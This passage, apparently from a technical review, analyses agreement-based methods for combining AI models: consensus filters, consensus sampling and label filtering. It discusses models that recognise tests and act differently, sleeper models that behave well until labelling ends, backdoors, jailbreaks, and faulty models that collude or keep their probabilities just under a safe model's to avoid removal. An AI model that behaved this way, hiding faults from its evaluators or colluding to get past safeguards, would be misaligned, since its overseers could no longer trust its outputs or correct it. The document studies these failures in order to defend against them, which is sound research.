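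Uneven memorisation can make the filter much less accurate. Suppose models A and B are right on 90% of yes/no questions, with independent errors, while C is right on only 60% of new questions but has memorised all the labelled cases. In the records, C's answer always matches the true answer, whatever A and B answered. If every pattern of answers occurs in the records, the unanimous filter returns C's answer to every query and is right 60% of the time. A majority vote, which uses no labels, would be right about 92% of the time. Methods that weight models by their accuracy on the same records would also favour C.

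If all three models had memorised the records, they would agree on every labelled case. The filter would then find a match only when they agreed on a query, and would return their shared answer. This would make it a unanimous vote, which could not correct an error that all three models shared.

Rewording test questions doesn't solve the problem. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new four-choice tasks, each with a right answer determined only by a secret fact. Singh then trained two copies of each of two models, giving each copy the secret facts for a different half of the tasks. Seeing a task's fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original wording and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on a reworded version. Without the fact, the models were right about 25% of the time, as expected by chance. The size of the effect depends on choices such as repeating each fact 32 times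 in training, so it is weak evidence of how much scores on real benchmarks are inflated.

Users can't rely on a detector to identify uncontaminated test cases. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which found that no existing method detects contamination reliably across different kinds of leak, levels of access to the model and stages of training. Keeping the test cases secret helps only for a time. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even benchmarks behind access controls can enter training data indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's outputs.

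### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in the two. If C performed worse on real queries than on the labelled cases, the records would again overstate its accuracy on real queries, and the filter would fail as it does with memorised cases.

Whether this happens on ordinary questions is unclear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covered 37 open models, found that a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

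Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning have given mixed results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that the same kind of edit changed open-weight models' answers only slightly, if at all. The risk may therefore be greater for an ensemble that monitors conduct than for one that answers factual questions.

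A user can address memorisation, test recognition and mismatched queries together by labelling real queries after the models have answered them. The user stores the models' outputs, later picks some of the queries at random, and has experts work out the true answers. The cases then come from actual use, the models answered them as real queries, and the experts' labels did not exist at the time. The cases may still not be independent, because many people may ask about the same event in the same week. If a vendor updates a model and the user reruns the old queries, the new version may also have seen them in training.

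### Answers in free text

Comparing a model's valuations of two houses makes sense, but correct answers to two legal questions can have nothing in common. Even if a good measure of distance between texts existed, an average of several true prose answers would be meaningless.

Automatic measures of similarity also distinguish poorly between models. Manrique and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of an expert's reference answer. All 15 models scored between 0.699 and 0.717, although their scores for factual correctness ranged from 0.31 to 0.45.

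Multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, but option B in one question is unrelated to option B in the next. A filter could learn that the answer is usually B when models 1 and 2 both output B, but it would have to learn the same rule separately for A, C and D.

Changing the question works better. Each model can judge whether a proposed answer is correct, as in the experiments by Turkmen and colleagues, so that every output and every label is "true" or "false". The models can instead give scores. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) studied panels of AI judges that rate a response on four or five attributes, so each output is a short list of numbers and there is an obvious way to measure the distance between two outputs. Human ratings of past responses could serve as the labels. In both cases the filter checks an answer that another system has written, and can't write a better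 one.

Verdicts and scores also satisfy the theorem's technical conditions. They stay within fixed limits, and with a finite number of possible outputs, the smoothness condition holds for some constant. Language models can answer the same question differently on two runs, but the proof still works if one treats the random draw as part of the input.

### Rare faults

If one query in 10,000 triggers a fault, a random sample of 1,000 labelled cases has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A sample would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

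As with the thatched houses, a rare fault barely changes the average error. If the filter is normally off by 0.2 and the fault puts it off by 4 on one query in 10,000, the mean squared error rises only from 0.040 to 0.0416. Yet a system that answers a million queries a day would encounter the fault about 100 times a day.

The filter's response to such a query depends on how many models fail. If only one model produces a wildly wrong number, the unanimous filter usually finds no match, and the user can abstain. The fault is harder to notice with yes/no answers, because ordinary mistakes produce the same patterns of answers.

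If all the models fail together and their outputs look normal, the filter fails too. For example, if the outputs are (9.0, 8.9, 9.1) but the true answer is 5.0, they match case D and the filter returns 9.0. More labelled cases would hardly help. If one query in 100 has a true answer of 9.0 and outputs near 9, these queries outnumber the faulty ones by 100 to 1, and the filter would return 8.96 even with unlimited data.

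Faults that are visible in the models' outputs take less work to deal with, because the user doesn't have to pick queries to label at random. Choosing queries based only on these outputs doesn't bias the filter, because the filter averages the labels separately for each kind of output. A user could therefore label every query for which the filter found no match, and the next query with that kind of output would have a precedent.

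Some faults in AI judges are common enough to show up in a random sample. In the system that Acharya and colleagues studied, the software recorded a zero for every attribute when it couldn't read a judge's reply. This happened in 3.4% of cases on average in one data set, and in up to 33% for the smallest judge with multilingual prompts. At 3.4%, a sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 34 such failures by a given judge.

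### Experiments with a planted fault

No published study appears to have run a COBRA-type filter on language models with a deliberately faulty member. The nearest experiments each lack something.

Turkmen and colleagues used the right kind of rule, since looking up answer patterns is in effect the unanimous filter for categories, but they did not deliberately introduce a fault. They also drew the labelled cases and the test cases at random from the same benchmark, which guarantees that the distributions match. Even so, with all 13 models, the rule did worse on general-knowledge questions than the best single model, which was wrong roughly 15% of the time.

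Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, planted faults but used a different rule. Three language models discussed whether a claim was true, and the experimenters told one or two of them to argue for the wrong answer while blending in. These adversaries proposed wrong answers 87% to 100% of the time. From about 25 labelled cases, the main method estimates how often each model backs each answer when a given answer is true. It then combines the models' statements by Bayes' rule, so support from a model that is usually wrong counts against an answer. Its accuracy on the claims was:

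| Rule | Uses labels | No adversary | One of three | Two of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | no | 73% | 57% | 37% |
| Dawid and Skene's procedure | no | 66% | 66% | 18% |
| Regression on the models' statements | yes | 75% | 81% | 87% |
| Stan and Napoletano's method | yes | 76% | 81% | 89% |

The methods that used labels did better with two adversaries than with none, because a model that is reliably wrong is informative. Dawid and Skene's procedure, which uses no labels, favored the adversaries' answers. The consensus filter should also benefit from models that are reliably wrong, since it too learns from past cases what a pattern of answers indicates, but this is still a prediction.

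The adversaries in this experiment also misbehaved on the labelled cases. Stan and Napoletano say their defence requires this, and that the misbehaviour must also continue in use and stay with the same model. A "sleeper" that behaves well until the labelling is over is still trusted afterwards. The same limit applies to the filter, because a sleeper's labelled cases and queries don't come from the same distribution. The estimates also transferred imperfectly between subjects. A simpler version of the method, with one reliability figure per model, beat the majority vote on two of three held-out sets of claims, but lost its advantage in accuracy when the subject changed to medical research.

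Discussion lowered accuracy because honest models gave in to the adversaries' arguments. With two adversaries, that simpler version was right 93% of the time using only the models' opening answers, and 74% using the whole discussion.

Robust aggregation rules protect against a faulty minority without needing labels. Acharya and colleagues corrupted some of the judges' scores, then took the geometric median of all the scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. When the corruption affected several attributes at once, the error was about 19% lower than with a plain average. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) tested robust aggregation with 17 models, 4 of them faulty. Neither approach can correct an error that most of the models share.

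### What a user can check

The conditions differ a good deal in how easily a user can check them:

| Condition | Does it hold for AI models? | Practical check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs and labels stay within fixed limits | Yes, for verdicts and scores | Look at the answer format |
| The panel stays the same | Only until a vendor updates a model | Record the version with every output |
| Labelled cases match the queries | Often not, for public benchmarks | Compare how often each pattern of outputs occurs in the records and in recent use |
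| The models never trained on the labelled cases | Doubtful, for public benchmarks | No reliable test; use real queries labelled after the models answered |
| The models behave alike in tests and in use | Unclear | Run stored real queries again as a test and compare the outputs |
| Enough labelled cases resemble the query | Not for large panels or rare faults | Count the matches for each query |

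Comparing patterns needs no labels, and it can reveal a change in a model or in the mix of queries. But the patterns could stay equally common while their meaning changed, and only new labels would reveal that. A modest number of labels is enough to detect a large change. If the filter's accuracy were still 90%, the probability of it getting 75 or fewer of 100 newly labelled queries right would be less than one in 10,000.

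## Consensus between the output probabilities of generative models

Labelled cases don't help when nobody can tell a good output from a bad one. A program can contain a security hole that no inspection would find, and an ordinary-looking picture or text can carry a hidden message (steganography). *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to combine generative models to guard against such harms without labels. The method, consensus sampling, requires the probability that each component model would have produced a given output.

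Language models can supply this number because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. People can't do the same for what they produce. In a talk about the method, Adam Kalai (2025) said that nobody can look at a picture of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat.

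If two models independently write the same text, returning it is fairly safe even if one of them is malicious, because the other wrote it too. Long texts almost never match exactly, so consensus sampling instead compares how likely each model was to write a given text. If one model writes a text that the other was about equally likely to write, returning it adds little risk.

The user chooses two numbers: s, the number of the k component models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The user doesn't have to know which s models are safe. For each query, the algorithm works as follows:

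1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce an output.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output fails, go back to step 1. After R failures, abstain.

Take three models, two of them safe, and three possible outputs: a and b, which are harmless, and u, which is unsafe. With s = 2, the numbers are:

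| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 (faulty) | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 68% |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |

Model 3 proposes u every time it is selected, and the algorithm always rejects u. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, so the chance of five failures in a row is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. With R = 5, the user therefore gets a harmless answer about 95% of the time and no answer otherwise.

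### The bound and its proof

The risk of a model is its probability of producing an unsafe output. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of consensus sampling is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof is short. Let $p_{(i)}(y)$ be the $i$-th smallest of the probabilities that the models assign to output $y$, and write

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y), \qquad f(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)$$

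In one attempt, the algorithm proposes $y$ with probability $f(y)$ and accepts it with probability $g(y)/f(y)$. The product is $g(y)$. With at most R attempts, the probability of returning $y$ is at most $R\,g(y)$. Now take any set $U$ of unsafe outputs and any group $S$ of $s$ models. The $s$ smallest probabilities for an output can't have a higher average than the probabilities from the models in $S$, so

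$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le R\sum_{y \in U} g(y) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(U)$$

Choosing the $s$ safest models for $S$ gives the result. The argument does not depend on what $U$ contains, so the bound holds for every definition of "unsafe" at once, including harms that nobody has thought of. It also holds for each query separately, whereas the bound for the consensus filter is an average over queries.

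The chance that one attempt succeeds is $Z = \sum_y g(y)$, so the abstention rate is exactly $(1-Z)^R$. Raising R makes abstention rarer but loosens the bound on risk.

Because the risk is multiplied by R, the safe models have to be very safe. In the talk, Kalai gave the example of models that people can trick into harmful answers 5% of the time. With R = 10, the bound on the risk would be 50%, which is too high to be useful. But if the safe models would plant a hidden security hole once in a billion programs, R = 20 still keeps the risk below 20 in a billion. For the same reason, Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and some jailbreaks work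 on many models at once.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit on how much information faulty models can leak. Their argument treats the safe models as having drawn R outputs in advance, so the faulty models can only determine which of these outputs the user gets, or that the user gets none. A choice among these R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 6 bits per query when R = 63. The leak can accumulate across queries, and over 1,000 queries it could reach 6,000 bits, enough for a paragraph of text.

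The algorithm will nearly always reject an excellent answer that only one model could have produced, because it cannot distinguish such an answer from an attack by that model. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback. They point to a random-number generator that seemed the most elegant design available when the US standards agency adopted it, but later turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor.

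### When faulty models agree

The bound requires s safe models, but not independent errors. Suppose model 1 still has the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0), while models 2 and 3 are both faulty, with (0, 0.1, 0.9). The two smallest probabilities now average 0.45 for u (from 0 and 0.9), 0.1 for b and 0 for a. These averages sum to 0.55, of which u contributes 0.45, so 82% of accepted outputs are unsafe.

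The bound holds here but is uninformative, because the two safest models have an average risk of 45%, and five times that is more than 100%.

The outcome depends on s and on whether the faulty models produce the same unsafe output. The table uses R = 5. In its last three rows, each faulty model still assigns probability 0.9 to an unsafe output, but not the same one.

| Faulty models | s | Abstention | Unsafe share of the answers given |
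| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1 | 100% | – |
| One | 2 | 5% | 0% |
| One | 3 | 0% | 33% |
| Two, same unsafe output | 1 | 59% | 0% |
| Two, same unsafe output | 2 | 2% | 82% |
| Two, same unsafe output | 3 | 0% | 60% |
| Two, different unsafe outputs | 1 | 59% | 0% |
| Two, different unsafe outputs | 2 | 59% | 0% |
| Two, different unsafe outputs | 3 | 0% | 60% |

With s = 3, the algorithm accepts every proposal, so it returns the output of a randomly chosen model. Setting s = 2 does worse than this random choice when two faulty models share an unsafe output, because the algorithm treats their agreement as evidence of safety, but it blocks their unsafe outputs if they differ. Since language models often share mistakes, a user who isn't sure that two of the three models are safe has good reason to choose s = 1. But then a single faulty model can block every answer, as the first row shows.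 The filter's agreement share α poses the same dilemma. An output that the safe models would never produce gets through only if at least k − s + 1 faulty models support it, so s = 1 corresponds to unanimity and, with three models, s = 2 corresponds to α = 2/3.

Consensus sampling doesn't identify the faulty model, but a user could record how often it rejects each model's proposals. When only model 3 is faulty, this record would correctly implicate it, because the algorithm accepts about 67% of the proposals from models 1 and 2 and none from model 3. When two faulty models agree, the algorithm accepts 72% of their proposals and 20% of model 1's. The record would then wrongly implicate model 1, the only safe model, as the leave-one-out count did when two models shared a fault.

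### How much language models overlap

Overlap is the probability that several models place on the same outputs. For two models, it is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. The two safe models in the first example have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues prove that if more than half of the models are safe, the abstention rate is at most $(1 - \Delta/s)^R$, where $\Delta$ is the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 of the safe models. In the first example, Δ/s is 0.45, which equals Z, so model 3 could not have raised the abstention rate any further.

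An overlap of 0.9 is unrealistic for long texts. Suppose two harmless models differ only in that, at each step of a text, one picks the first of two wordings 60% of the time and the other 50%. Their overlap is 90% for one step, about 31% for 100 steps and about 0.14% for 1,000 steps. If a third, faulty model assigns zero probability to their texts, reducing the abstention rate to 5% at 1,000 steps would take more than 4,000 attempts per query, and the risk bound would grow by the same factor.

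Real models may overlap more than this, because a good model tends to stick to whichever convention a text already uses. If the first choice determined all the later ones, the overlap would stay at 90% at any length. Still, Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation and say that even benign language models may overlap very little.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) inspired consensus sampling. In it, Vyas, Kakade and Barak tried to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. They split the training data in two, so that each protected work was in only one half, and trained a model on each half. Their combined model returns each output with a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which amounts to consensus sampling with k = 2 and s = 1. The combined model is at most 1/overlap times as likely to copy a work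 as the model that was not trained on it.

Vyas and colleagues measured this factor one token at a time, using pairs of small language models trained on separate parts of the same collection of web text. On average, its logarithm was 7% of the next token's entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the token is) for models with 350 million parameters, and 13% for models with 125 million. They found this encouraging for copyright, since the chance of reproducing a long text by accident shrinks faster with length than the factor grows. The same figures are less encouraging for consensus sampling, because the gap between the models in each pair grew with every token even though they had the same design and the same kind of data.

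The overlap is high for single tokens, but applying the rule to each token in turn loses the protection. Suppose model 1 has memorised a passage and gives each next token of it a probability of 0.99, while model 2, which was not trained on it, gives each one 0.3. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.3 for the memorised token and totals at most 0.01 across all the alternatives, so the combined model continues the passage at least about 97% of the time. It would reproduce 20 tokens in a row about half the time, while model 2 alone would do so about 3 times in 100 billion.

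*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure in a closely related rule that takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each token. One of the two models clearly dominated the combined text, which suggested that this model had memorised it. The paper's own method tracks the text so far and gives less weight to whichever model has dominated it. This cut the copying of training text by a factor of more than 25 in a deliberately hard test, where both models had gone through their training examples 50 times.

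Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. The simplest is to use the method for short, tightly specified answers, such as yes/no decisions or chemical formulas. Another is to let a small, trusted model write the answer with hints from the large ones, so that every version comes from roughly the same distribution. A user can also multiply the acceptance probability by $2^L$ (up to a maximum of 1), which makes abstention much rarer but multiplies the risk bound by the same factor. Models from different developers are more likely to fail independently, which makes it more plausible that s of them are safe, but they probably also overlap less.

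### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and that faulty models can make this worse by manipulating their probabilities. The first example illustrates the second point. If model 3 were sound, with the probabilities (0.55, 0.45, 0), Z would be 0.95 and five failures in a row would almost never happen. The faulty model 3 reduces Z to 0.45 by giving a and b a probability of zero. The bound on risk still holds, but the user gets fewer answers.

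Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. It starts with the same R attempts and stores every rejected output. If all the attempts fail, a fallback phase begins:

1. Keep the s stored outputs that had the highest acceptance probabilities (or all of them, if R is smaller than s).
2. For each one, add up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it.
3. Return the output with the largest sum.

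Step 2 ignores the smallest probabilities, so a faulty model can't rule out a good output by giving it a probability of zero. But a faulty model can also give an unsafe output a very high probability, and the fallback then favors that output. Suppose two safe models share no outputs, and each splits its probability evenly between two harmless phrasings. A faulty third model always returns an unsafe output u. With s = 2 and R = 2, both attempts fail because no two models can produce the same output. The sum in step 2 has only one term, which is 1 for u and 0.5 for each harmless phrasing. The fallback therefore returns u whenever the faulty model made either of the two proposals, which happens 56% of the time. Picking a model at random would return u only 33% of the time, and plain consensus sampling would always abstain.

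Cui and colleagues nevertheless claim a bound on risk. Their proof starts from a correct inequality:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

Here $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe output. The next step in the proof is that Z is above zero, so $(1-Z)^R$ is negligible for a suitably large R. That doesn't follow. If Z is 0.001 and R is 33, the algorithm reaches the fallback 97% of the time. Reducing that to one in a million would take about 13,800 attempts. In the final version of the bound, R also can't exceed the number of models, so the user would need about 13,800 models too.

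The term isn't negligible in the paper's experiments. Reliable Consensus Sampling enters the fallback exactly when plain consensus sampling would abstain, and plain consensus sampling abstained between 72% and 83% of the time.

No other fallback could make the claim true. If three models share no outputs and one of them is faulty, a rule that always returns one of the models' outputs must take at least a third of its answers from one particular model. If that model is the faulty one, at least a third of the answers can be unsafe, even though the other two models have no risk. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that for any rule that never abstains, there is some output and some group of s models for which the rule is at least 1/Z times as likely to return that output as the group is on average. When Z is small, no rule can guarantee both that it always answers and that the risk stays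 low.

### What the experiments measured

Cui and colleagues tested both methods in simulations. They built the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of three Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests, and created the faulty models by altering those probabilities. Their main measure, the "safe rate", is the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe model. An abstention therefore counts against a method just as an answer from a faulty model does. Separating the two gives a different picture (in per cent of runs):

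| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from a faulty model | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than half faulty | Consensus sampling | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 |
| Fewer than half faulty | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Half faulty | Consensus sampling | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 |
| Half faulty | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 81.5 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Faulty models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 |
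| Faulty models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0 |

The new method gave far more answers from safe models, but it also returned answers from faulty models about twice as often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad answer does compared with no answer. A user might well prefer the new method for a maths question, but abstaining looks much better for code that could contain a hidden security hole.

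The collusion result does reveal a real weakness in plain consensus sampling. Of the few answers it gave, about nine in ten came from faulty models. The bound allows this because it limits unsafe answers as a share of all queries, not as a share of the answers given. When the safe models hardly ever agree, even a small amount of unsafe output can make up most of what gets through. A user who sees very frequent abstention should therefore be more suspicious of the answers that do arrive. (An answer from a faulty model isn't always unsafe, though. In the example with two faulty models, they sometimes propose b.)

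### A rule for removing a suspected model

Cui and colleagues add a feedback rule, the only part of either method designed to identify a faulty model. After each answer, the system records which model gave that answer the highest probability. If someone later judges the answer unsafe, the system leaves that model out for similar queries. In the simulations, about 90% of the models the rule singled out were faulty.

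This would help in the example where two faulty models agree. Once someone recognised u as unsafe, the rule would remove model 2 or model 3, since both give u a probability of 0.9 and model 1 gives it zero. With s still at 2, consensus sampling on the remaining pair would average their probabilities and return u 45% of the time. With s = 1, it would return only b. Removing one faulty model isn't enough unless the user also lowers s or the rule is applied again.

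The verdict on an answer is a kind of label, so the feedback rule gives up the main attraction of consensus sampling. It also can't help with the harms that motivated the method. If no inspection can find the hidden message in a picture, nobody will report the picture as unsafe, and the rule will never take effect. Colluding models could also try to avoid removal by keeping their probabilities for an unsafe answer just below some safe model's, where that is possible. The rule also depends on reliable records, so Cui and colleagues require that models can't deny or change the probabilities they reported, and suggest enforcing this with cryptographic tools such as a blockchain.

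Both sampling methods need truthfully reported probabilities. Many companies offer their models only as a service that returns text without probabilities. For such models, Cui and colleagues propose asking each model to score every candidate answer. Because these scores aren't probabilities, the proof of the bound no longer applies.

### Comparison with the consensus filter

Biau and colleagues' filter selects past cases that resemble the query, while consensus sampling selects outputs that several models could have produced for the query itself.

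| | Consensus filter (COBRA) | Consensus sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it needs | Labelled cases that resemble the query | Every model's probability for any given output |
| What it returns | An average of known answers, or their most common class | An output that one of the models wrote |
| What it bounds | Average squared error, compared with the best component model | Chance of an unsafe output on each query, compared with the s safest models |
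| When it has no answer | No labelled case matches | The models overlap too little |
| A fault that most models share | Can correct it, if the labelled cases include it | Tends to return the faulty output |

Both methods can handle yes/no verdicts, so we can compare them directly on these. Suppose three models judge a false claim and give the verdict "true" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. With s = 2, consensus sampling averages the two lowest probabilities for each verdict, giving 0.55 for "true" (from 0.2 and 0.9) and 0.1 for "false" (from 0.1 and 0.1). So 85% of its answers are "true". Even with s = 1, two thirds of them are. The unanimous filter would return "false" if past claims with a pattern near (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) had mostly turned out to be false.

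But consensus sampling has the advantage when nobody has seen the fault before. Suppose a rare phrase makes one model write code with a hidden security hole. The filter can't average programs, and its records would probably contain no such query anyway. If the other models don't share the fault and s is set correctly, consensus sampling's bound holds even the first time the phrase appears, although the user may get no code.

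## Choosing training data by agreement between models

Developers also use agreement between models earlier, to choose which cases a new model will learn from. They usually keep a case only if several models give it the same label. This filter can affect any prediction the new model makes, whereas COBRA's selection rule affects one prediction at a time.

### Cleaning labels that already exist

Brodley and Friedl discard a training case if most of their classifiers (the majority filter) or all of them (the consensus filter) contradict its label. Either filter can discard a correctly labeled case or keep a mislabeled one.

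Suppose there are three classifiers with independent errors. Each wrongly flags a good case with probability $a$ and misses a bad label with probability $b$. Then the filters have these error rates:

| | Discards a good case | Keeps a bad label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority filter | $3a^2(1-a) + a^3$ | $3b^2(1-b) + b^3$ |
| Consensus filter | $a^3$ | $1-(1-b)^3$ |

When $a$ and $b$ are both 24%, the majority filter discards about 15% of good cases and keeps about 15% of bad labels. The consensus filter discards only 1.4% of good cases but keeps 56% of bad labels.

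Brodley and Friedl tested both filters on five data sets, using a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier. They swapped some labels between classes that people easily confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland, then filtered the data and trained a new classifier. These are the results for satellite data on land cover, with a nearest-neighbour classifier as the final model (in per cent). The noise level is the chance that a case from one of the easily confused classes got a wrong label:

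| Noise level | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, majority filter | Accuracy, consensus filter | Good cases discarded (majority, consensus) | Bad labels kept (majority, consensus) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.5 | – | – |
| 10 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 17, 6 | 9, 25 |
| 20 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 82.8 | 20, 7 | 18, 42 |
| 40 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 29, 10 | 37, 66 |

At a noise level of 20%, the nearest-neighbour classifier used alone had two error rates of 24%, as in the calculation above. The consensus filter discarded five times as many good cases as the formula predicts (7% against 1.4%), probably because the classifiers found many of the same cases difficult. The other two classifiers may also have been less accurate.

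The majority filter usually produced the better final classifier at high noise levels, so on these data sets keeping a mislabeled case did more harm than discarding a good one. Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce. They also found that filtering and voting work well together. At 20% noise, a vote of three classifiers was right 80.1% of the time when they were trained on unfiltered data and 85.4% after consensus filtering.

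The label errors in these experiments were random and unrelated to the classifiers. Systematic errors are harder to detect. As Brodley and Friedl point out, if one process labelled all the data, the test set contains the same systematic errors as the training set, so a high test score may only mean that the classifier has learned those errors.

### When the models supply the labels

Language models now often write the training labels themselves. For *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark on international accounting standards, three language models labelled 20,000 items. All three agreed on 11,161 items, and human analysts labelled nearly all the rest. The unanimous items went into the training data for one part of the system without anyone checking them by hand, so a mistake that all three models made would have gone unnoticed.

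Researchers use similar rules to select speech data and web text. *Better Semi-supervised Learning for Multi-domain ASR Through Incremental Retraining and Data Filtering* (2025) has three speech recognisers transcribe the same audio and prefers segments whose transcripts differ least. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) keeps a web document only if three models all rate its quality above a threshold. Models trained on the selected text did better than models trained on text from an existing rule-based filter, and a stricter threshold improved results further. In Spanish, the looser threshold gave better results than the rule-based filter while keeping over 9% more text.

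Brodley and Friedl's consensus filter discards a case only if every classifier rejects it, so one faulty classifier can't remove a good case by itself. Keeping a case only if every model agrees reverses this rule and lets one faulty model remove any number of good cases.

### How many wrong labels survive

Take two labellers that each get 10% of yes/no labels wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases and both are right on 81%. They agree on the other's label in 82% of cases, and 1/82 of those labels, or 1.2%, are wrong. If the error correlation is 0.4, the false-agreement formula puts both labellers wrong on 4.6% of cases, and the result is quite different:

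| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.4 | Exact copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 81.0% | 84.6% | 90% |
| Only one wrong (discarded) | 18.0% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1.0% | 4.6% | 10% |
| Wrong labels among those kept | 1.2% | 5.2% | 10% |

For any error rate $p$ and error correlation ρ, the share of wrong labels among those kept is

$$\frac{p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)}{1 - 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}$$

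The labellers agree more often as the kept data get worse, so a high rate of agreement is no evidence of clean labels. The rate of disagreement doesn't settle the matter either. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples, even when both models came from the same family. A disagreement rate of 18% fits two labellers that are each wrong 10% of the time with independent errors. It also fits two that are each wrong 30% of the time with an error correlation of 0.57, in which case 26% of the agreed labels would be wrong. (For safety labels, some of the disagreement may also reflect questions with no clear right answer.)

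Adding labellers may not help. Suppose the correlation of 0.4 arises because every labeller fails on the same 4.3% of cases and makes independent errors on 6% of the others. Then 5.2% of the unanimous labels are wrong with two labellers, 5.7% with five, and 7.6% with ten. The share rises because each new labeller's independent errors remove some cases the others labelled correctly, while the cases on which every labeller fails always pass the filter.

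### One faulty labeller

Suppose models A and B are each wrong on 10% of cases and model C on 40%, all independently. If the filter requires all three to agree, 0.8% of the kept labels are wrong, and errors made by C alone never reach the training data. But the filter keeps only 49% of the cases. Requiring agreement between just A and B would keep 82%, with 1.2% of the kept labels wrong.

C's faults also show up in the record of disagreements. C is the odd one out on 33% of cases, and A and B on 9% each. Anyone running the filter can count these cases without knowing the true labels. C's higher rate is a good reason to look at it more closely, but it doesn't prove that C is faulty, because A and B may share a fault that C doesn't have.

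### A fault that the next model learns

When all the labellers share a fault, the filter keeps the wrong labels and the next model trains on them. How much harm this does depends on whether the errors follow a common rule. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They corrupted some of the rewards and compared the resulting change to the model with the change that correct rewards would have produced. A score of 1 means the same direction, and a negative score means that training pushes the model the wrong way:

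| Wrong rewards | Errors at random | Errors by a rule about length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. The rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. Random errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while errors that follow a rule add up.

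Agreement filters are best at removing scattered errors, which training tolerates fairly well anyway. If two labellers both mark every message that mentions a drug as unsafe, the filter keeps all of those labels, and the next model can easily learn that rule. Some shared errors are less dangerous because they occur on hard cases that have nothing else in common, so they give the next model no simple rule to learn.

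### Hard and unusual cases

Filtering by agreement also leaves fewer hard cases in the next model's training data. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and two labellers each get 40% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones wrong, independently within each group. After filtering, hard cases make up only 6% of the data, and 31% of the remaining hard cases have a wrong label.

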